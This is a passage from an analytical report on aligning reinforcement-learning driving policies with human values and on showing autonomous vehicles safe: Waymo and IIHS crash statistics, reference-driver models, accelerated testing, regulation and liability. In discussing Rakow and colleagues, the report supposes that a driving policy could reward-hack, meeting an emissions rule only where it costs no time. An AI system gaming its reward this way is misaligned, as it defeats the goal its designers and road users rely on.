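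Mbrice and colleagues tested two moral theories. Under utilitarianism, the correct action was the one that hit the fewest pedestrians. Under their version of Immanuel Kant's ethics, it was always to keep course, so a policy could get every case right without using its input. They therefore treat the Kantian test as a check that the software works. The test reveals little about Kant's ethics, since the rule would make a car hit five people even if the next lane were empty.

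For the utilitarian half, two college students with no training in ethics looked at pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one. A reward model trained on their choices supplied 70 per cent of the reward. The trained policy chose the utilitarian action in only 17 of 40 test cases (42.5 per cent). When the team removed the human feedback and trained on a reward calculated from each case, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent.

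Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice to saving the most people, and that the policy learned this preference. Their results suggest a more ordinary explanation. The policy trained on human feedback did swerve right but never left, even though swerving left was the correct action in half of the 200 cases. A dislike of causing harm by swerving would apply in both directions, so it cannot explain why the policy avoided only the left.

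A policy that always swerved left would have been correct in 50 per cent of the 200 cases. During training, the learned reward levelled off while the true utilitarian score kept falling, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to noise in the raters' choices. Two raters are too few to distinguish a shared moral view from one person's habits or from a reward model that learned badly.

The experiment raises a difficulty for developers who want a policy to follow a particular moral theory. They should not expect ordinary people's choices to teach it that theory, because many people don't hold it. If the aim is instead to follow public opinion, a low utilitarian score is not a failure. To check whether the policy follows public opinion, developers would have to test it on new choices by many other people.

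### Rules, habits and reputation

An early way to add values was to give extra reward for ethical behaviour. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) tested this in a toy game in which a fast car encountered injured cats in the road. The extra reward taught the car to avoid the cats without significantly increasing collisions.

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the ordinary reward instead. It separates written rules, such as speed limits and priority at junctions, from unwritten habits, such as how sharply people usually accelerate. If the policy picks an action that breaks a written rule, the software carries out the closest legal action. A network learns the habits from driving data and predicts a normal range of speeds for each situation.

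The policy also has a reputation, a number w between 0 and 1. When its chosen speed is outside the legal or normal range, its reputation drops at once. The researchers allow a margin of 1 km/h, so a choice 0.4 km/h outside the range lowers w to 0.6, and a choice 1 km/h or more outside lowers it to 0. After that, each step of good behaviour raises it slowly:

new w = w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001

up to a maximum of 1, where α sets how quickly the system forgives. Rewards are multiplied by w and penalties by 2 − w. At a reputation of 0.6, a reward of 20 becomes 12 and a penalty of 1 becomes 1.4.

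If α is high, a policy is penalised only lightly for breaking a habit. Varys and colleagues show this on a small grid where the shortest route crosses a lawn. With α = 10, a policy that crosses the lawn recovers its reputation in four steps and gets a return of 86. With α = 1, recovery takes ten steps and the return falls to −8. Going round the lawn gives a return of 67 in both cases, so designers can lower α until going round gives the higher return.

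The main experiment used one simulated junction, where the car had to cross a road whose traffic had priority. The table shows how long the crossing took.

| Training | Time to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 15 s | Accelerated abruptly to avoid having to wait |
| Learned habits only | 16 s | Accelerated normally but ignored the other car's priority |
| Rules and habits, α = 0.5 | about 20 s | Hurried more than the reference drivers |
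| Rules and habits, α = 0.1 | 22.5 s | Waited like the reference drivers |
| Reference drivers | 21.7 to 22.5 s | Stopped to give way |

The results support using both rules and learned habits. The rules did not cover harsh acceleration, and the policy that learned only habits could break the habit of giving way, like any other habit, for a reward. The learned habits also included some speeding, which the rules prevented.

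However, the reference drivers were simulated too, using the same standard driver model that supplied the safety rules, with varied top speeds and acceleration. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reproduce known habits, but not that it can recover the habits of real drivers.

Varys and colleagues count a policy as aligned if a statistical test finds no significant difference between its driving and the reference data. This standard is weak because a test can also miss a difference when there is too little data. The standard also counts any common habit as a value. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell antisocial behaviour from considerate behaviour if both are legal and occur in the data.

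### Settling conflicts before the car drives

AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a dog running into the road while another car approaches. The driver can hit the dog, swerve towards the other car or leave the road and perhaps hit a tree. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) argue in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* that developers should look for such conflicts during design instead of leaving the car to solve each one as it happens.

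One process for building in values starts with a rough guess at what people value and a simple model of road users' goals, beliefs and possible actions. Software searches the model for situations in which the car cannot satisfy every value. Developers show these situations to the people affected, revise the model and repeat. For example, cyclists may feel threatened by cars that pass at a legal distance. Showing them the same pass in different light and on different road surfaces could reveal that spray or noise matters as well as distance.

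Each part of the model suggests a different repair, and each has a counterpart in a learned policy:

- *Beliefs.* The car may not notice the cyclist's discomfort, so engineers can add sensors or another input to the network.
- *Actions.* They can forbid close passes, which for a learned policy means a mask or a safety filter.
- *Goals.* They can make a short journey time less important, which means changing the reward weights.

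Rakow and colleagues also propose value-aligned operational design domains. An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as certain roads and weather, in which an automated vehicle may drive itself. Their version also specifies which values the car may trade against one another and when it must hand the decision to someone else. In their motorway example, the car may balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic on its own. The driver has agreed to a trip up to 20 per cent longer, and the car asks the driver if it is 85 per cent confident that the trip will exceed that limit. If it is 70 per cent confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

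Handing the decision to a human works for slow decisions such as choosing a route. It helps much less with sudden events such as a dog in the road, because nobody can take over in a second, and a driverless taxi has no driver to ask. Rakow and colleagues require a fallback manoeuvre for handovers that fail. For sudden events, the choice of fallback is the ethical decision, and developers have to make it in advance.

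Rakow and colleagues do not test their proposal in an experiment. They also leave open how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. One rule they consider would require the car to put environmental concerns before efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. A policy trained on that rule could engage in reward hacking by saving fuel wherever this did not lengthen the trip and ignoring emissions everywhere else.

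### What would show that a policy is aligned?

The experiments so far mostly test whether a method can make a policy match a standard that the researchers chose.

| Study | Test | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Okhrin | 75 recorded scenes | The risk estimates that also supplied the training cost |
| Mbrice and colleagues | 40 written cases | Answers from the team's own rulebook |
| Varys and colleagues | One simulated junction | Simulated drivers |
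| Korecki and colleagues | One simulated junction at six traffic levels | Stops, waiting times and speeds |

Such tests are a reasonable first step, because a method that fails its own standard will not meet a harder one. But Li and Okhrin's policy is graded on the risk estimate it was trained on, so it could do well even if the formula gets cyclists' fear or injuries wrong. Korecki and colleagues say a more formal measure of alignment would be valuable. Nobody in these studies asked the people affected by a policy whether they accepted its behaviour.

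A stronger test would have cyclists, pedestrians, passengers and other drivers watch the same encounters, each from their own position, and say which behaviour they would accept. The judges should not be the people whose choices trained the reward model. The researchers would also need to report each group's verdict separately, since high ratings from passengers could raise the average enough to hide that cyclists were frightened.

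The choice of comparison policy matters as much as the choice of judges. Li and Okhrin's selfish policy, which ignored everyone else's risk, still looked far more considerate than the ordinary one. To show that a method has added values, researchers have to compare it with an equally cautious policy that has no ethical term, and they should tune both with the same effort.

Some values are easier to check than others. A town that has set a maximum wait can measure whether waits at its signals exceed it, and measure again when traffic changes. A fair division of risk between a cyclist and a passenger is much harder to verify, because injuries are rare and a simulator's estimate of them depends on its assumptions about how people move. Developers can still record how closely and how fast their cars pass cyclists on real roads, and publish those figures alongside the delays to passengers.

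## How can a learned driver be shown to be safe enough?

A company can measure within weeks how closely its cars pass cyclists, because they do it thousands of times a day. Deaths are much rarer. A fleet may have to drive hundreds of millions of miles before anyone can tell whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do, and its developers will have changed the software many times by then. Developers therefore also count milder crashes, compare the car with a model of a careful driver, and test it in simulated traffic designed to create dangerous situations.

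### How many miles without a death?

If deaths happen independently at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when r × n is about 3. After n miles with no deaths, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates the 2025 death rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that it is safer. After 100 million miles without a death, the upper limit on its death rate would still be 3 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate. The required distance grows as roads get safer. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their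 Lowest Levels In History*, reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to 294 million miles.

Each death lengthens the distance further.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 273 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 6 | 1.08 billion |

A fleet with six deaths in 1.08 billion miles has about half the death rate of human driving. So even if a car is twice as safe as human drivers, proving it would typically take about a billion miles.

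By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the first row. Its record includes at least one death. The Arizona news article *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit the rider and drove off. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but a comparison that leaves such crashes out of Waymo's record must leave them out of the human record too. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately, and groups them with serious injuries.

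The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark. It includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo has driven little, and it counts a death in a two-car crash once, although both cars were involved. The average vehicle is therefore involved in a fatal crash more often than the rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles suggests, which makes the target of 273 million miles somewhat too strict.

### Waymo's record on city streets

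Waymo publishes its crashes per million miles for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, next to an estimate for human drivers on the same kinds of streets. Both rates count every crash a vehicle was in, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
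| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, against the 58 that Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The count is small, but chance can't explain a gap this wide, because the 95 per cent upper limit for a count of three is about eight.

Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because people fail to report about 32 per cent of them to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would still be 74 per cent, instead of 82. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It can't adjust for the time of day because it lacks the necessary mileage data.

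Critics have raised other objections:

- *Its cars are new and full of sensors.* Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that a comparison with the average car, which may be old, mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo's answer is that such braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one in front, and those make up about a quarter of all crashes. That would be one crash in eight. Waymo's largest advantage is at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It also cites an insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.
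- *Its cars often drive empty.* The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that an empty car contains nobody to injure. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbags fell by as much as crashes with injuries.
- *The average driver is a low standard.* The human rate includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

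The first two objections explain little of the gap, but the third is valid and limits what can be proved from the record. The figures also exclude freeways. According to *Data*, Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

### What a software update does to the evidence

Many versions of Waymo's software drove those 271 million miles. Waymo pools their results, and points out that researchers do the same with emergency braking systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is sensible for judging whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but the pooled results are weaker evidence about a newly released version.

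Strictly, the count of failure-free driving used in the rule of three restarts at zero whenever an update could change how the car drives. This is a practical concern with a learned policy because retraining can change its behaviour in situations the engineers did not mean to affect. In the merging experiment described earlier, a larger network trained on the same reward stopped on the slip road instead of joining the traffic.

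Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the next three months. At that pace, a single version would need about 16 months without a death to reach 273 million miles. The table shows how many crashes to expect in 50 million miles.

| Outcome | At Waymo's usual rate | If an update doubled that rate | Human drivers |
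|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 34 | 67 | 189 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 15 | 29 | 81 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.6 | 1.1 | 10.5 |

Engineers would notice within three months if injury crashes doubled, but they could easily miss a doubling of serious ones, because they would have a one in three chance of seeing none. In practice, they have to judge the risk of rare, severe crashes from common, mild ones. That fails if an update affects the two differently. For example, it might prevent many gentle bumps but make the car worse at recognising an overturned lorry.

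Road authorities face the same shortage of events when they judge learned speed limits, as on I-24.

Before releasing a version of its driver, Waymo writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the version poses no unreasonable risk. It later uses crash data to check that this process works. The order is reasonable, but Waymo both writes the argument and sets the criteria for accepting it.

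### The insurers' count

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* gives the figure as "roughly 65 percent" and dates it to last year, but the study supports neither.

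Companies have to report far smaller incidents to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), than people report to the police, which made the two kinds of report hard to compare. As IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park used to count as a crash. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant reports, which left 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. They then read each crash's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

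Only 22 per cent passed that test. Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The results by city look odd next to Waymo's own.

| City | IIHS, police-reportable crashes, 2021 to 2024 | Waymo, injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
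| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |

The Austin result in the IIHS column comes from a small sample. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that San Francisco's low figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. If the city's police record few minor crashes, human drivers there will look safer than they are. Waymo's weighting towards dense districts may also widen the gap between the columns.

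Overall, the IIHS method probably understates Waymo's advantage. The researchers counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would report, but only the human crashes that people did report, and about half of all crashes go unreported. The Inquirer adds that Waymo stayed off freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. If freeways carry more than 22 per cent of the miles, as they probably do around Los Angeles, human drivers' crash rate on city streets is higher than their overall rate of 4.06.

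Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash description by hand will not work for much larger fleets. They also could not calculate a crash rate for any company but Waymo, because the law requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, but gives no rate. Outsiders would have to guess Tesla's mileage to calculate one, so the claim deserves much less confidence than either count of Waymo's crashes.

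### Comparing the car with a careful driver

A crash rate cannot show whether a good driver would have avoided a particular crash, so engineers simulate the same encounter with a model of a human driver in place of the automated one. Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, represents a "non-impaired" driver with "eyes on the conflict" and mainly estimates when such a driver would react. In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), which also determines what the driver does next.

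Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the method behind it. At each moment, the simulated driver does the following:

1. It estimates the other car's distance and speed from how large the car looks and how quickly it seems to grow. It does not perceive growth below a threshold.
2. It imagines many paths the other car could take. It favours paths that follow the traffic rules until the other car breaks one.
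3. It measures how badly its current plan fits what it now expects, and adds this "surprise" to a running total.
4. When the total crosses a second threshold, it abandons the plan and compares a limited number of new ones.
5. It picks the plan with the best expected result. It prefers to keep its speed and lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, and leave a margin. If it cannot avoid a collision, it tries to reduce the impact speed.

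The first step accounts for some late reactions. A car seems to grow at a rate of roughly its width times the closing speed, divided by the distance squared. For a car 1.8 metres wide and a closing speed of 5 m/s, that is 0.0009 radians per second at 100 metres and 0.0036 at 50 metres. If the threshold were 0.003, the modelled driver would not perceive the closing speed until the gap was about 55 metres. The modelled driver also needs 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals.

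Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand to match how humans respond when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. They then tested it with the same settings in a third situation, where a car turns into the driver's path without giving way. They report that it closely reproduced human timing and choice of manoeuvre. This is a good test because a model tuned too closely to the first two situations would probably have failed in the third.

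The model has limits as a standard for judging cars. Schumann and colleagues assume that the other vehicle does not react to the driver, and they wrote separate traffic rules for each situation. Four of the seven researchers worked at Waymo, and ReD is now used to evaluate Waymo's cars. Small changes to the surprise threshold would make the reference driver react sooner or later, which would make the test stricter or easier. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check how much such choices matter.

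*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a different reference, a large model trained on recordings of human driving. It argues that earlier rule-based references handle encounters with only one to three road users and provide little information about ride quality. Because recordings contain few emergencies, a learned reference may be better for judging everyday driving, such as how much room to leave when merging, than for judging crash avoidance.

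### Test traffic that causes trouble

Simulation can supply the miles that a new software version lacks, but most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses RL to train the surrounding traffic instead of the car. The other vehicles mostly drive as they do in recorded traffic, but at chosen moments one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in.

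A more dangerous test produces more crashes, so researchers must correct the count. They weight each crash by the probability of its events in real traffic divided by their probability in the test.

Suppose a car cuts in on 1 real trip in 10,000, and the trained traffic raises this to 1 in 10. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 test trips produce 100 cut-ins and 40 crashes, the estimated crash rate is 40 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 4 per 100,000 trips. Ordinary simulation would give the same rate, because 1 in 10,000 trips has a cut-in and 40 per cent of those end in a crash, but it would need a million trips to produce 40 crashes.

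The hard part is teaching the surrounding traffic which dangerous moves to make, and how often. Its reward is zero unless the car under test crashes, in which case it receives a penalty that grows with the crash's weight. A high weight means that the test produces this kind of crash too rarely compared with real traffic, so the penalty pushes the traffic towards the crashes that matter most for the estimate.

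Ordinary RL failed even at the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible, because almost none of the training data was relevant. Feng and colleagues solved this by deleting the 99.3 per cent of steps in which a crash was not a near possibility. Gigaflow's developers later did something similar by discarding samples with a low advantage.

On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million test drives of 400 metres in ordinary traffic, but only about 91,000 in the trained traffic, a reduction by a factor of 2,100. On a simulated copy of a German roundabout, the number fell from 8.91 million to 3,760. The researchers also ran a real Lincoln with the open-source driving software Autoware around two test tracks while its computer received simulated cars as if they were on the road.

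A test that causes more crashes is not necessarily more accurate. When the researchers trained the traffic on its own latest experience, crashes rose steadily but the estimated crash rate came out too low, probably because the traffic kept repeating the crashes it had already learned to cause and produced too few of the others. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate policy that never changed.

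Accelerated testing suits software updates because developers can rerun the whole test on each version. But its results depend on how accurately it models ordinary traffic. If wrong-way drivers appear in the recordings a tenth as often as they do on real roads, the estimated rate of those crashes will also be ten times too low. And if the simulator contains no floodwater, testing in it cannot reveal that a car drives into floods.

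Test results also depend on how the other drivers behave, and a car tested only among cautious drivers will look safer than it is. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026), researchers trained three PPO drivers with different penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. When each drove among copies of itself, the most aggressive collided 4.4 per cent of the time and the most cautious never did.

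### Failures that crash rates miss

Some dangerous behaviour rarely ends in a crash, or causes harm that nobody traces to the car. Engadget lists several recent cases:

- Waymo recalled its cars after several drove into flooded streets, and issued another recall for driving into closed roads and construction zones. Its cars have also broken the safety rules around school buses.
- Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 after one failed to recognise smoke and drove into an active emergency.
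- In Wuhan, China, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road.

Streetsblog reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. A car that delays an ambulance for two minutes could cause a death that would not appear in its crash record.

The Wuhan failure also violates the rule of three's assumption that events are independent. Cars with identical software can all make the same mistake in the same minute, which human drivers seldom do. A fleet might therefore drive hundreds of millions of safe miles and then fail everywhere at once.

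Crash statistics partly reflect the effects of sudden stops. In Waymo's data, 88 of about 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. That was only 48 per cent fewer such collisions than expected from human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. Other drivers probably caused most of these crashes by following too closely, though a car that brakes for no good reason makes them more likely.

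A sudden stop can also hurt people inside the car without a collision. A TechCrunch investigation of workplace-injury records, cited by Engadget, found dozens of injuries among test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2025, including sprains and whiplash, often from sudden braking. Federal crash reports cover only incidents with physical contact, so they would miss most of these injuries.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can work as public relations that plays down unusual failures, according to Infobae. That criticism is fair when a company uses an average to dismiss a specific fault. Raw crash counts can also mislead by overstating the danger. Infobae reports 797 crashes involving Waymo cars in six months of federal records, but that count includes any contact. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles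 or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

Public reports do not show whether an RL-trained component caused any of these failures. A car might drive into floodwater because its sensors misclassified the water as wet tarmac, because the map showed an open road, or because the training reward had no penalty for deep water. Each fault needs a different repair, so regulators could ask companies to replay a failure in simulation with one component corrected at a time and publish which correction prevented it. Until then, the recalls provide evidence about whole vehicles but little about RL.

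### Who sets the standard?

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA can order companies to report crashes and can press for recalls, but it has mostly acted after something went wrong. According to Streetsblog, the agency said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first such standards. The article, an opinion piece, argues that these should cover unusual situations as well as ordinary driving. A company would have to show what its car does when a police officer waves it through a red light, and what a remote helper may authorise. Crash rates could not replace these tests, because such situations are too varied and too rare.

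IIHS wants better national data, including mileage from every company. Collecting it would be a cheap first step and would settle disputes like the one over Tesla's record.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes drunk and distracted driving. Waymo's 82 per cent advantage would not by itself show that a car meets it. Comparing the car with a reference driver addresses the question directly, but regulators would still have to choose whose reference driver to use and how quickly it reacts. The Act also makes a company responsible for how the car drives, so the person in the driving seat does not face prosecution for the software's mistakes. In 2025, the government planned to bring the whole system into force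 in the second half of 2027.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when they are safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. Providers of such systems have to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. For cars, the Act mostly leaves safety to the EU's existing vehicle approval system.

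It is less clear how the Act applies to a learned traffic signal. In Lemgo, the network proposed a phase and a conventional logic unit enforced the clearance times. A town could argue that the logic unit is the safety component and the network only affects delay. That argument is reasonable for collisions between cars that both have a green light, but weaker for other risks, such as pedestrians crossing on red because the network has made them wait for many minutes.

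### Rewards, rules and liability

In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser link how a car learns to how the law might control it, using agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party gets another to act in its interest. An employer can specify what a worker must do, which works when the right action is easy to describe in advance, or pay for results, which works when success is easy to measure.

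On this account, imitation learning is behaviour-based and RL is outcome-based. A behavioural rule works well for stopping at a red light, whereas merging is hard to describe step by step but easy to judge afterwards. Some tasks, such as keeping a safe distance, may need both approaches.

Legal liability, too, may or may not give a manufacturer enough reason to make its driver safer. Under negligence, a victim has to show that the driver or manufacturer was careless. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Suppose a larger safety margin would cost a company $2 million a year and prevent five crashes that each do $1 million of harm. Under strict liability, the margin would save the company $5 million in damages, so the company would add it. Under negligence, if victims could prove carelessness in only one crash in five, the margin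 would save only $1 million, so the company would leave it out.

Proving carelessness is especially hard with a learned policy. A court can judge whether a written rule, such as a minimum gap, was sensible, but a neural network contains no such rule. Di and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting decisions as a weakness of outcome-based control. This is a good argument for strict liability, at least for crashes the car causes. The company controls the reward, the training and the safety filter, and is better placed than a victim to find out what went wrong.

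Holding companies liable for outcomes brings back the problems of reward design. A company might train its car to minimize the compensation it expects to pay, much as Knox and colleagues suggested expressing every part of a reward in money. But courts often award more for injuring a high earner, whose lost wages are larger. Training on those figures would reward the car for taking more care around people in wealthy districts.

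Liability also covers only harm that someone can trace to the car and sue over. It gives a company little reason to keep out of an ambulance's way when nobody can prove that the delay harmed the patient. Here, a behavioural rule that a regulator can test before the car is on the road, such as clearing the lane within a few seconds of a siren, would prevent more harm than the threat of a lawsuit.
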